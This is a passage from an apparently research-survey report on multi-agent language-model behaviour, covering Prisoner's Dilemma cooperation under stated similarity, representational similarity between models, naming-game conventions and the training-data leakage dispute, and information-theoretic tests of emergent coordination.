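Three of Kim's weaker models fit this account. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku had median guesses of 50, 33 and 22 regardless of the opponents, and these are the first three steps of the textbook solution. Stronger models may have learned to associate humans with a guess near 20 and rational opponents with 0. This is only a possibility, because Teo's models are smaller and older than most of those that passed Kim's test.

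### Graded similarity

Kundu and colleagues described the other agent by a similarity percentage instead of a name. Nine models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and stated how similar, as a percentage, the other agent's decision-making was to its own. The researchers varied this percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten decisions at each level. The payoffs were 2, 1, 3 and 0, for which their equilibrium theory puts the switch to cooperation at 50% similarity.

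The prompt defined similarity as how alike the two agents' reasoning and conclusions are when they face the same strategic problem. An earlier version used only the phrase "you are X% similar to your opponent", which the models interpreted in at least three ways. Some interpreted it as possibly referring to similar style or values.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) changed from full defection at 0% to full cooperation at 100%. All six reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%.

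GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. GPT-4o, the oldest model, mixed cooperation and defection at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but above that it went back to defecting every time.

The models' written reasoning partly explains the results. GPT-5.4 mini wrote that defecting earns more whatever the other player does, and that a player who reasons the same way will therefore defect too. This is how a causal decision theorist would reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument at 100% similarity. At 80%, it sometimes treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would match its choice, and calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. The assumption that both players reason identically can therefore seem to support defection if the model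 has already concluded that defecting is rational, or cooperation if it treats its own choice as still open.

These differences between models may not last. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to be more favourable to evidential decision theory.

### Calculation or a cue to be nice

To test whether models were treating any mention of similarity as a cue to cooperate rather than responding to the payoffs, Kundu and colleagues increased what each player gains when the other cooperates, by 3 points and then by 7. In theory, this lowers the similarity threshold for cooperation from 50% to 20% and then to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once the similarity score reached 10% to 30%. When the researchers instead multiplied all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold at 50%, the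 models behaved much as they had with the original payoffs. With more room to reason, Gemini switched to cooperation more sharply and at about 50%, as the theory predicts.

Another model classified the written explanations. By its classification, maximising one's own points was an important consideration at every similarity score, while concern for total welfare was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations. Written explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its decision, but here they are consistent with how the models responded to the payoffs. The models that cooperated mostly seem to have done so because they judged it best for themselves.

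The prompt's wording still influenced some models. An agent that is 20% different is 80% similar, but when the prompt stated the difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. Gemini hardly changed. The models also did worse in a three-player public goods game, although the theoretical threshold was again 50%. Gemini mostly cooperated from 60% similarity upwards, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time.

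### Scores that carry no information

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict what the partner will do. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models take this into account by telling them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included the agents' behaviour in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, moral dilemmas, exam questions and a questionnaire about everyday interests, such as how much they would like to drive a bus. For two other sources, an outside process assigned each agent a series of die rolls or coin tosses, and the score measured how well the two series matched, so it reflected only chance.

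The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the score's source was, but most behaved much the same whatever the source. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from dice or coins. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated those scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random series matched completely. In the original experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable.

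Gemini's results show that a model can calculate well from a score without checking whether the score is meaningful. Such a model is easy to exploit, since anyone who controls the score could get it to cooperate with a partner that will defect. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

The models also produced similarity scores themselves. Each model read another model's answers and explanations on a benchmark and rated how similar the two models were, without seeing its own answers or being told what the rating was for. The ratings were generally high, and they depended more on the model giving the rating than on the model being rated.

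The clearest mismatch came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions on which the models often gave different answers but still rated one another as similar. When the researchers used the actual rate of agreement as the score, the models almost always defected and earned an average of 1.02 points, barely more than the 1 point for mutual defection. The average rose to 1.62 when the researchers used the models' own ratings instead. The models gave lower ratings when they saw only the answers, so they may have been responding to a shared style of explanation.

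Similarity scores can still support a good deal of cooperation. When the score was based on agreement on moral dilemmas, the average was 1.73 points, or 0.73 on the scale used above for other mechanisms. That is between mediation (0.695) and contracts (0.801).

### Shared reasoning without shared identity

Long and Teplica's prompts named the opponent, which also implied that it would reason like the player. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) separated these two pieces of information by telling agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Their study covered seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. Agents cooperated as much with a stranger that would reach the same conclusion as with a copy that would, so they were responding to the expectation that their choices would match rather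 than recognizing themselves.

This agrees with the theory, in which cooperation depends on how closely the players' choices are linked, not on whether they share a name. It may also help explain why the effect of names was so unstable, since with only a name, each model must estimate how closely its opponent's choices will follow its own. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction about being rational had opposite effects on different models. This is less surprising given that decision theorists disagree about whether a rational player should cooperate with its twin.

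The foundation-model agents of Meulemans and colleagues settled on cooperation when they planned ahead. They inferred how similar their partner was to them from behaviour instead of reading a similarity score. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents read either a full record of their earlier games with the partner or a record of how both had played against the same third parties.

This comes closer to recognition, because the agents had evidence of how their partner behaved. But a record of past games can also show that the partner returns favours, which can be reason enough to cooperate if the two will meet again. Records of games against third parties partly avoid this problem, but they still show whether the partner is generally cooperative. For this reason, Kundu and colleagues gave their agents only a number. A useful further test would pair an agent with a partner that cooperates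 just as often but in different situations. If the agent is inferring similarity, it should cooperate less with this partner than with one whose record matches its own.

### Similarity inside the network

Similar models might also work well together without reasoning about their similarity. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) studied this in 276 pairs drawn from 23 openly available models. In 23 of the pairs, the two models were identical.

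To measure similarity, the researchers gave both models in each pair the same 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and recorded the activity in each layer at the end of every passage. A pair scores high if passages that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. The scores ranged from 0.11 for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to 0.92 for Microsoft's Phi-4 paired with itself. Identical models score below 1 because the measure averages over all pairs of layers, including those at different depths.

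The pairs then played four games:

| Game | What the players do | Estimated improvement as similarity rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | One player gives a one-word hint, and the other guesses a secret word | 88% more correct guesses |
| Public goods | Both contribute to a pot that grows by 30% before they share it | 35% more money |
| Dividing a dollar | Both demand a share and get nothing if the demands exceed a dollar | 30% more money |
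| Number game | Both try to guess two-thirds of their average | 4.5% higher scores |

Potter and colleagues call all of this cooperation, including success at word guessing, which is coordination. Only the public goods game clearly tests cooperation in the sense used here, because a player in that game can gain by contributing less.

The researchers checked several other explanations. In the public goods and dollar games, similarity still predicted better results after they controlled for the distance between the players' choices, but in the number game it no longer did. Similarity also still mattered after they controlled for differences in general ability. When they controlled instead for model size, shared model family, shared vocabulary and whether the two models were identical, similarity remained the strongest predictor across the four games, but its effect with these controls was very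 small, at about 0.06 standard deviations between the bottom and the top of the similarity scale.

Similarity in the first third of the layers was the best predictor. Potter and colleagues interpret this to mean that shared basic word meanings matter most, which would fit the large effect in word guessing. In the other three games, each player also saw the other's reasoning after every round, so similar models may simply have been better at interpreting each other's reasoning. However, similar pairs produced less varied stories and haiku after brainstorming together.

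None of these effects requires an agent to refer to itself. Two copies may work well together because they learned the same associations in training, even if neither identifies the other as a copy.

### The kind of self-reference these games show

Most of the cooperating models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment used stated similarity to choose their moves. The best evidence is that the similarity threshold at which they cooperated changed with the payoffs. This report earlier defined the most demanding level of self-reference as choosing a different move because of what one expects oneself or a copy to do, and these models seem to do something like this. But they could do it without a self-model, because the prompt gave them the similarity score and they could make the same calculation for two strangers whose choices match 80% of the time. Za and colleagues' result also suggests that the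 agent's identity plays little part in such choices.

The own-name effects and most of the differences in Kim's index show only that models have expectations about a label. The effects of names also varied too much with the wording to suggest that models have a stable view of themselves.

None of these games shows that an agent can recognise a copy of itself. More direct tests, two of which Long and Teplica cite, have had mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models can to some extent tell their own writing from that of other models and people. Davidson and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick out their own answers from a set and found no consistent ability to do so. The models tended to choose whichever answer they judged best.

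The cooperation in Kundu and colleagues' single-round games came from a sentence in the prompt and from how training had disposed each model to respond to it, so it was not emergent in the sense used here. Interaction may have played a part in the studies with repeated play. Long and Teplica's players could react to each other's contributions, and the players in three of Potter and colleagues' games could learn from each other's reasoning. Some of Meulemans and colleagues' agents had to discover their similarity from earlier games with each other.

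## Shared conventions in groups, and the dispute over training-data leakage

In the one-round games with copies, an agent could work out its best move before anyone else had acted. An agent can work out less in advance when choosing a name for an object, because no name is better than another until others use it. Groups that settle on a shared name are therefore natural to study for behaviour that comes from interaction.

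### The naming game

The standard experiment is the naming game, which researchers have run with simple programs and with people. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) adapted it for language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in May 2025. Their version repeats five steps:

1. The simulation picks two agents at random from the group.
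2. It shows both agents the same list of names, in an order shuffled separately for each, along with a record of that agent's own last five interactions.
3. Each agent picks a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their records, which drop the oldest entry once they are full.

The main experiment used 24 agents and a list of ten letters. Each prompt described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asked what Player 1 should pick to maximise its own points. It did not mention a group, so the agents had no reason to think that their partner kept changing. They earned points for matching their partner but nothing for group-wide agreement, so the game tests coordination rather than cooperation.

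### Consensus and collective bias

Groups of agents running on each of four models agreed on a single name. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the 15th round of pairings, and those running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

With the full alphabet, Llama 3 groups always settled on "A". Interaction is hardly needed to explain this, because individual agents overwhelmingly picked "A" before interacting. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore also tested the letters Q and M alone, because agents with empty memories showed no significant preference between them. If interaction had no effect, each letter should have won about half of the 40 runs.

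| Model | Runs won by M | Runs won by Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 |

The researchers call this collective bias. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak evidence on its own, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The Llama results are far too uneven to be chance.

### How a small lead grows

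To find the source of the bias, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 different memories and recorded its next choice. With no memory, it picked M 50.8% of the time. After one interaction, it nearly always repeated its choice after a match and switched after a mismatch, and the two letters stayed about even.

Agents began to favor M at the third interaction. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, picked M next 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history, first Q against M and then M against Q, picked Q only 45% of the time. If the eight likely histories at this point were equally common, 56.3% of all agents would pick M.

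Memory can turn a lead of this size into consensus. Suppose, as a simplification, that each agent picks whichever name most of its last five partners used. If 56% of choices in the group are M, the chance that at least three of five partners chose M is about 62%. Once 62% of choices are M, that chance rises to 71%, and repeating the calculation gives 85% and then 97%. The models follow a less regular rule, but the feedback is similar because agents meet the leading name more often and match on it more often.

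Baronchelli said in an announcement by Quadir, of City St George's, University of London, that bias "can emerge between agents". That is true of the outcome, but a single model already has a bias towards M when it responds to certain histories. This bias doesn't show up when the model is tested with an empty memory. Interaction produces the histories that reveal the bias, and then increases it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested a base version of Llama 3.1, which had not been fine-tuned, with two random strings as names. It began almost neutral and favoured one string 63% of the time after a single interaction, so fine-tuning is not the only source of such biases. But the base model was much less likely to repeat a successful choice. After matching on the less favoured string, it chose that string again only 47% of the time, while the fine-tuned model repeated either letter at least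 99% of the time. Fine-tuning may therefore explain much of the tendency to repeat successful choices, which keeps a convention stable, although the two tests used different names.

### Committed minorities

Agents that refuse to follow a convention can also overturn it. The researchers started groups in full agreement on one letter, then added agents programmed to always use the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents were needed to convert the rest.

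| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. For the models, it depended heavily on which letter the group already used. Llama 3.1 groups switched from Q to M with no committed agents, whereas Llama 2 groups gave up M only when committed agents made up two-thirds of the group. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups, which also had the weakest collective bias, the two letters were equally easy to replace.

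### The objection from training data

Shortly after publication, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) challenged these conclusions in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They made two objections.

Barrie and Törnberg's first objection concerns the simulation's code. In the classic naming game, two players who match delete every other name from their lists, which makes later matches on that name more likely. They found this rule in the code for the language-model version and concluded that an agent's later use of the name was "trivial".

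Their main objection is training-data leakage. The models' training text probably includes research on coordination games, and an observer who sees only the choices could not tell whether the agents had remembered a result or worked out a convention themselves.

As evidence, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether they recognised the setup, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the final outcome. GPT-4.1 answered that players would "lock in" to the first choice that worked, but did not identify the game as the naming game.

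Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the names would help, because a model could still recognise the game's structure. An entirely new game or control over the training data would convince them more, and they mention that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might also help.

### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended the deletion rule as a standard part of the naming game and argued that loyalty to a successful name can hinder wider agreement. If one pair matches on Q, another matches on M and all four agents keep using those names, the group never agrees.

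They used the same reasoning to argue against training-data leakage. When they asked eight models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. The advice to lock in makes sense against one opponent but would prevent consensus in a group whose members keep changing partners. The agents reached consensus because they did not follow the advice rigidly.

The researchers also point out that groups gave way to a committed minority and that Llama 3.1 groups dropped Q unprompted, which agents acting out a script that ends in stable agreement should not do. The literature on coordination also gives no reason to prefer M to Q. The researchers chose a game with equivalent options partly for this reason, and they concede that leakage may spoil other experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing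 if the other rejects the offer.

### What leakage would and would not explain

Either leakage or the stated reward could explain why agents repeat a successful name. The reward makes repetition sensible even for an agent that has never read about such games. A tendency to repeat successful names and switch after failure may be enough to produce consensus, so a group's agreement is weak evidence about where the behaviour came from.

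*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that groups can reach consensus with little contribution from the agents when the program updates their word lists. One agent proposes a word, and the listener, also a model, is asked a yes-or-no question about adding it to its list. After a yes, the program deletes every other word from both agents' lists. In groups of 150, Llama 3.1 8B often said yes to words it did not have, and Phi-3 often said no to words it did have, yet both generally reached consensus. The researchers derive that a group tends towards order when 3π is greater than 1 + 2φ, where π is the probability that a listener accepts a word it knows and φ is the probability that it accepts one it doesn't. Listeners that reject a fifth of the words they know and accept half of those they don't would still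 meet this condition, since 3π would be 2.4 and 1 + 2φ would be 2.

Recall of published results explains the collective bias much less well. No published experiment has shown that M beats Q, and different models trained on much the same literature had different biases. Training must still have shaped these biases, perhaps through the associations of particular letters, but that is a learned tendency rather than recall of a result.

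The results on committed minorities fall in between. A model could have learned from its training data that a determined minority can overturn a convention, but an agent that keeps meeting a new name has good reason to adopt it even without that knowledge. The thresholds were between 0% and 67%, so the models do not appear to have been reproducing the human figure of 25%.

The reply goes too far when it treats the models' belief in a single opponent as a strong sign that they were not using prior knowledge. A model can apply a general lesson about coordination without recognising the experiment. Such knowledge also would not settle everything in advance. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people, but even economists would have to find out which name the others were using.

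### Changing the game to test for leakage

As Liu and colleagues point out, researchers cannot identify the rule behind a group pattern just by observing the pattern, so they have to intervene. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using 12 fairly small open models. His naming game also had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions, but at first every agent saw the names in the same order.

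Ten of the models formed conventions, some suspiciously fast. In the five fastest groups with complete records, each of the first 20 pairs matched on the first name in the list, although random choices would match only one time in ten. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents were retrieving an answer rather than negotiating.

He then gave every agent its own shuffled list. The same five groups still agreed on one name but took 75 to 129 interactions, compared with 50, the earliest point at which his test could detect consensus. Gemma 2 went from 130 interactions to 250, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached consensus in only two of three runs. The original list order had obscured a period of negotiation. Agreement was still much easier than in the classic game with simple programs, which took a median of 2,076 interactions, because the agents shared a preference for certain names. Flint Ashery and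 colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this problem does not affect their results.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each experiment. Their answers did not predict their behaviour, which weakens Barrie and Törnberg's main evidence.

Leakage was easier to see in games with a well-known human result. In one version of the ultimatum game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so refusing any lower offer earned more. Qwen3 32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was near one third of the total, where people typically start to accept. In another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating was the better move in every round. The same model cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, a move that would have earned more in the standard game.

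Small changes to the prompt also determined whether some groups formed conventions. Phi-3 groups did so in 90% of runs when the prompt described each agent's persona in a sentence, but in none when it gave the same information in a table. Llama 3.1 8B groups never agreed under the standard prompt, but always did when the agents had self-interested personas. The prompt can therefore cause a group's failure to agree as well as its success.

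### Group size

In August 2026, researchers at City St George's and two partner universities showed that the number of agents in a group can change which convention the group adopts. Their paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), continues the earlier work. Its first author, Ariel Flint Ashery, now publishes as Flint.

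Running a language model for every choice in a very large group would cost too much. But with two names to choose from and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either name for each memory, then simulated agents that drew their choices from these probabilities. The results closely matched those of groups running live models. The study covered GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen's QwQ-32B, with 11 pairs of socially loaded words such as "her" and "his". Group sizes ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir.

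Interaction could strengthen a model's existing preference, create one where individual agents were neutral, or reverse one. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when tested alone, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Phi and Qwen groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences.

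Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose as follows:

| Agents in the group | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a couple of chance matches early on can fill most agents' memories with either word. In a large group, chance effects from different pairings tend to cancel out, leaving the agents' shared bias toward one word. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time gives more heads than tails in about 57% of three-toss series but in 99.9% of series of 1,001 tosses. Above some size, every group that reached consensus chose the same word. This threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups often failed to agree at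 all on two word pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more".

In some cases the losing word would also be a stable convention if a group adopted it, but no group above the threshold size adopts it when starting with empty memories. Anagnou and Salge point out that a researcher who studied only large groups would therefore see the same outcome every time and might conclude that no alternative existed.

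The stored probabilities come from one model answering alone, but combined with the rules for pairing and memory, they are enough to reproduce the group's behavior. The collective bias is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense because it follows from the parts and their rules. Its direction comes from the model's training, but it appears only after the agents interact.

Flint and colleagues call a mismatch between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", which here does not imply a conflict with human values. When they had agents give short reasons for their choices, bias again grew with group size. But every group consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) has since reused the stored probabilities to study the effect of which agents can meet.

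What agents can see may also matter. Flint and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that could see the whole group's choices failed to agree once the group exceeded a certain size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined opinions in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the pull of the majority was the same or slightly stronger, while the agents' own leaning towards one opinion tended to be weaker. The effect of group size therefore differs between kinds of interaction.

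### What the game fixed in advance

Flint Ashery and colleagues supplied the list of names, the random pairing, the reward for matching and the form of each agent's memory. The agents could not decline to play, add a name, suggest a vote or warn one another about a committed minority. As in other games with a fixed set of moves, they could settle on a name but not invent the practice of naming. Even in De Nobili and colleagues' version, with its 10,000 possible words, the program drew a word for any agent that did not yet have one.

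Within those limits, when agents start without a shared favourite, a whole group's agreement on one letter meets this report's standard for emergence. The reward covered only pairs, the agents did not know that a group existed, and they had to influence one another before they all chose the same letter. The early agreement in Bin Tareaf's unshuffled groups does not meet the standard, because each agent would have picked the first name on the list anyway. To test whether agents can invent naming, an experimenter would have to give them an open channel and a task that is easier with shared names, without supplying the names or rewarding their use.

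## Measuring whether a group is more than its members

When a group settles on one letter, it is easy to see that its members agree. It is harder to tell whether agents that behave differently are dividing up a task or just happen to differ. Ten agents may also do better than one only because they make ten attempts. Researchers have two main ways to test whether a group is more than its members. They can search records of the agents' behaviour for information that is present only in the group as a whole, or they can compare the group's results with those of the same number of agents working alone.

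### Information that only the whole carries

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. A truthful report of the flip gives 1 bit of information about the result, while a weather report gives none.

Suppose two people each flip a coin, and a lamp lights up only if the coins differ, a rule called "exclusive or". An observer who sees one coin still has no idea whether the lamp is on, so each coin alone carries 0 bits about the lamp. Seeing both coins shows whether the lamp is on, so together they carry 1 bit. This is synergy, information about an outcome that several sources carry jointly and none carries alone.

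If both people reported the same coin instead, their information would be redundant, because either report would do. Information that only one source has is unique to it. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits what two sources say about an outcome into these parts:

total information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

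Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task.

The data alone do not determine the sizes of the four parts. Researchers can calculate the information in the first source, in the second and in both together, which gives three equations for four unknowns. They therefore have to define one part, usually redundancy. A common definition counts the smaller of the two sources' individual amounts as redundant. If the lamp lights up only when both coins land heads, the coins together carry 0.81 bits and each alone carries 0.31. By this definition, 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.50 are synergistic. Riedl and Rosas also describe a method that measures how much someone could reveal about the lamp without revealing anything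 about either coin. By this method, the synergy of the same two coins is 0.31 bits.

Synergy does not prove that the agents interacted, either. The lamp's wiring combines the two people's coin flips, so they need not have met. An experiment's scoring rule can likewise combine agents' choices and produce synergy even if the agents ignore one another.

### A guessing game without communication

Riedl applied these ideas to language models in an October 2025 study, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The study used a game from research on human groups. Each of ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents cannot talk, see one another's guesses or find out the size of the group, so they can influence one another only through the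 shared feedback. Because they succeed or fail together, the game tests coordination rather than cooperation.

Agents that all use the same strategy usually get stuck. Suppose ten agents must reach a target sum of 55, and each guesses the middle of its remaining range, rounded down. They all guess 25, then 12, then 6, and each time the sum is too high. They then guess 3, 4 and 5, and each time the sum is too low. Each agent now knows that 5 is too low and 6 is too high, and there is no whole number in between. If they all alternate between 5 and 6, the sum alternates between 50 and 60 and never reaches 55. Five agents guessing 5 and five guessing 6 would hit the target, but because all the agents get the same feedback, none has a reason to choose one number over the other. Simple programs that follow this halving strategy solve the game only when the target is divisible by the size of the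 group.

Riedl's prompts recommended the halving strategy to every agent. In the plain condition, they added nothing else. In the persona condition, each agent also received one of 20 invented personalities, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition (the psychological term for reasoning about what others think), agents received both a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. In each condition, Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents and 100 groups for each of four other models.

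### Three tests of the group's behaviour

The main test, which Riedl calls the practical criterion, asks whether the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members do. The whole is the group error, the difference between the sum and the target. Each part is one agent's difference from an equal share of the target, which would be 5.5 for a target of 55. The score is

S = I(group error now; group error next) − Σ I(agent's guess now; group error next)

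where I is mutual information and Σ adds up the terms for all the agents. If the current group error carries 0.6 bits about the next one and each of the ten agents carries 0.02, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A positive score suggests that the whole carries something its parts lack.

A negative score is harder to interpret, because synergy could still be present. If the ten agents are near copies and each carries 0.5 bits, the formula subtracts the same information ten times, and the score is 0.6 − 5 = −4.4. Riedl and Rosas also caution against relying on a positive score when the agents' terms are close to zero, since it may reflect only how predictable the group error is.

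The pairwise test calculates how much synergistic information two agents' current guesses carry about what both will guess next, without needing a measure of the whole group. Riedl did this for all 45 pairs in each group and took the median.

The three-agent test measures how much information three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error. This total shows how closely the agents' behaviour is tied to the group's progress. The test then subtracts the information given by the most informative pair. If nothing remains, the third agent adds no information beyond that pair.

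### Shuffling identities and shuffling time

All these scores can be above zero by chance, so Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled data, the surrogate tests mentioned at the start. One shuffle randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents, so guesses of 4, 6 and 6 might become 6, 4 and 6. The sum stays the same, but an agent that always guessed low no longer does. If a score falls after this shuffle, it depended on agents keeping consistent roles.

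The other shuffle, the time shift described earlier, breaks the alignment between agents. If a score falls after this shuffle, it depended on what the agents did at the same moment. In another version, Riedl cut the whole group's record into two-round blocks and shuffled the blocks.

Both shuffles leave some false signs of coordination. For example, two agents that both lower their guesses over the game will look related even if neither responds to the other. Riedl therefore subtracted steady trends from each agent's guesses and, in a separate check, subtracted the behaviour of the simple halving programs.

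### Results for GPT-4.1

The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target, but their test results did differ. The p-values in the table give the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance were at work.

| Test | Plain | Personas | Personas and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above shuffled data | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
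| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' information about the next group error | None detected (p = 0.97) | None detected (p = 0.85) | Clearly present (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Information added by the third agent | Slight (p = 0.03) | About zero | About zero |

Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the practical criterion at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence from this criterion comes instead from pooling all 600 groups, whose scores tended to be slightly higher than those of the shuffled data.

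Synergy also did not indicate good teamwork. The plain groups passed the practical criterion and often the pairwise test, yet three of their agents together gave no information about where the group was heading. Riedl describes these groups as chaotic and suspects that the third agent's slight contribution came from chance and from the swings between too high and too low.

Riedl's project page credits the theory-of-mind prompt with "strong, sustained emergence capacity". Emergence capacity is the paper's term for what the pairwise test measures, but fewer groups passed that test with this prompt than in either of the other conditions. The prompt clearly tied the agents' guesses to the course of the group. Since the third agent added no information, the agents mostly shared the same information, and the paper attributes the groups' stability to alignment between pairs.

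The agents also became more distinct, according to a separate statistical test for lasting differences in how high each agent guessed or how its guesses changed over the game. More persona groups than plain groups had such differences, and theory-of-mind groups had them most often. In one of these groups, an agent chose 8 to cover the lower part of the range in case others picked 9 or 10.

Linking synergy and redundancy to success is difficult because groups stop playing once they hit the target, so failing groups have more time to develop patterns. Riedl therefore measured both only over the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had already finished. Neither alone predicted success, but groups did better when both were high (p = 0.014). This fits the game, in which agents need to pursue the same target with different guesses.

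### How the other models differed

The other models show more clearly that being different is not enough:

| Model | Groups that hit the target: plain, personas, theory of mind | Groups whose agents differed significantly: plain, personas, theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% |
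| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% |

Agents running on the small Llama model differed from one another in most groups, but the groups rarely succeeded and mostly swung between too high and too low. Personas raised the success rate for all four models. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction raised it by only two points for the larger Llama and lowered it for the other three.

All four models passed the pairwise test when Riedl pooled their groups. The pooled comparison with shuffled data on the practical criterion was significant only for the larger Llama and Qwen3. Some other versions of this test were also positive for Gemini.

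Qwen3 had trouble finishing its reasoning. An agent told that 8 was too low and 9 too high would reread the instructions repeatedly, without accounting for the possibility that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl added a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. That line may have affected the results, because an agent that repeats its guess makes the game easier for the others.

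### How much the result depends on the method

Each group provides very little data. If guesses count only as high or low, a pair of agents has four possible states in each round and 16 possible combinations across two consecutive rounds, yet nearly a quarter of the groups finished before round ten. With so few observations, unrelated records often look related, which inflates estimates of mutual information. Comparing these estimates with ones from shuffled data of the same length removes much of the bias.

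Riedl used only two categories for this reason, but a guess just above the dividing line then counts the same as one far above it. The tests can therefore miss small adjustments or wrongly count a small step across the line as a change of behaviour. Three categories preserve more detail but create 81 combinations for each pair.

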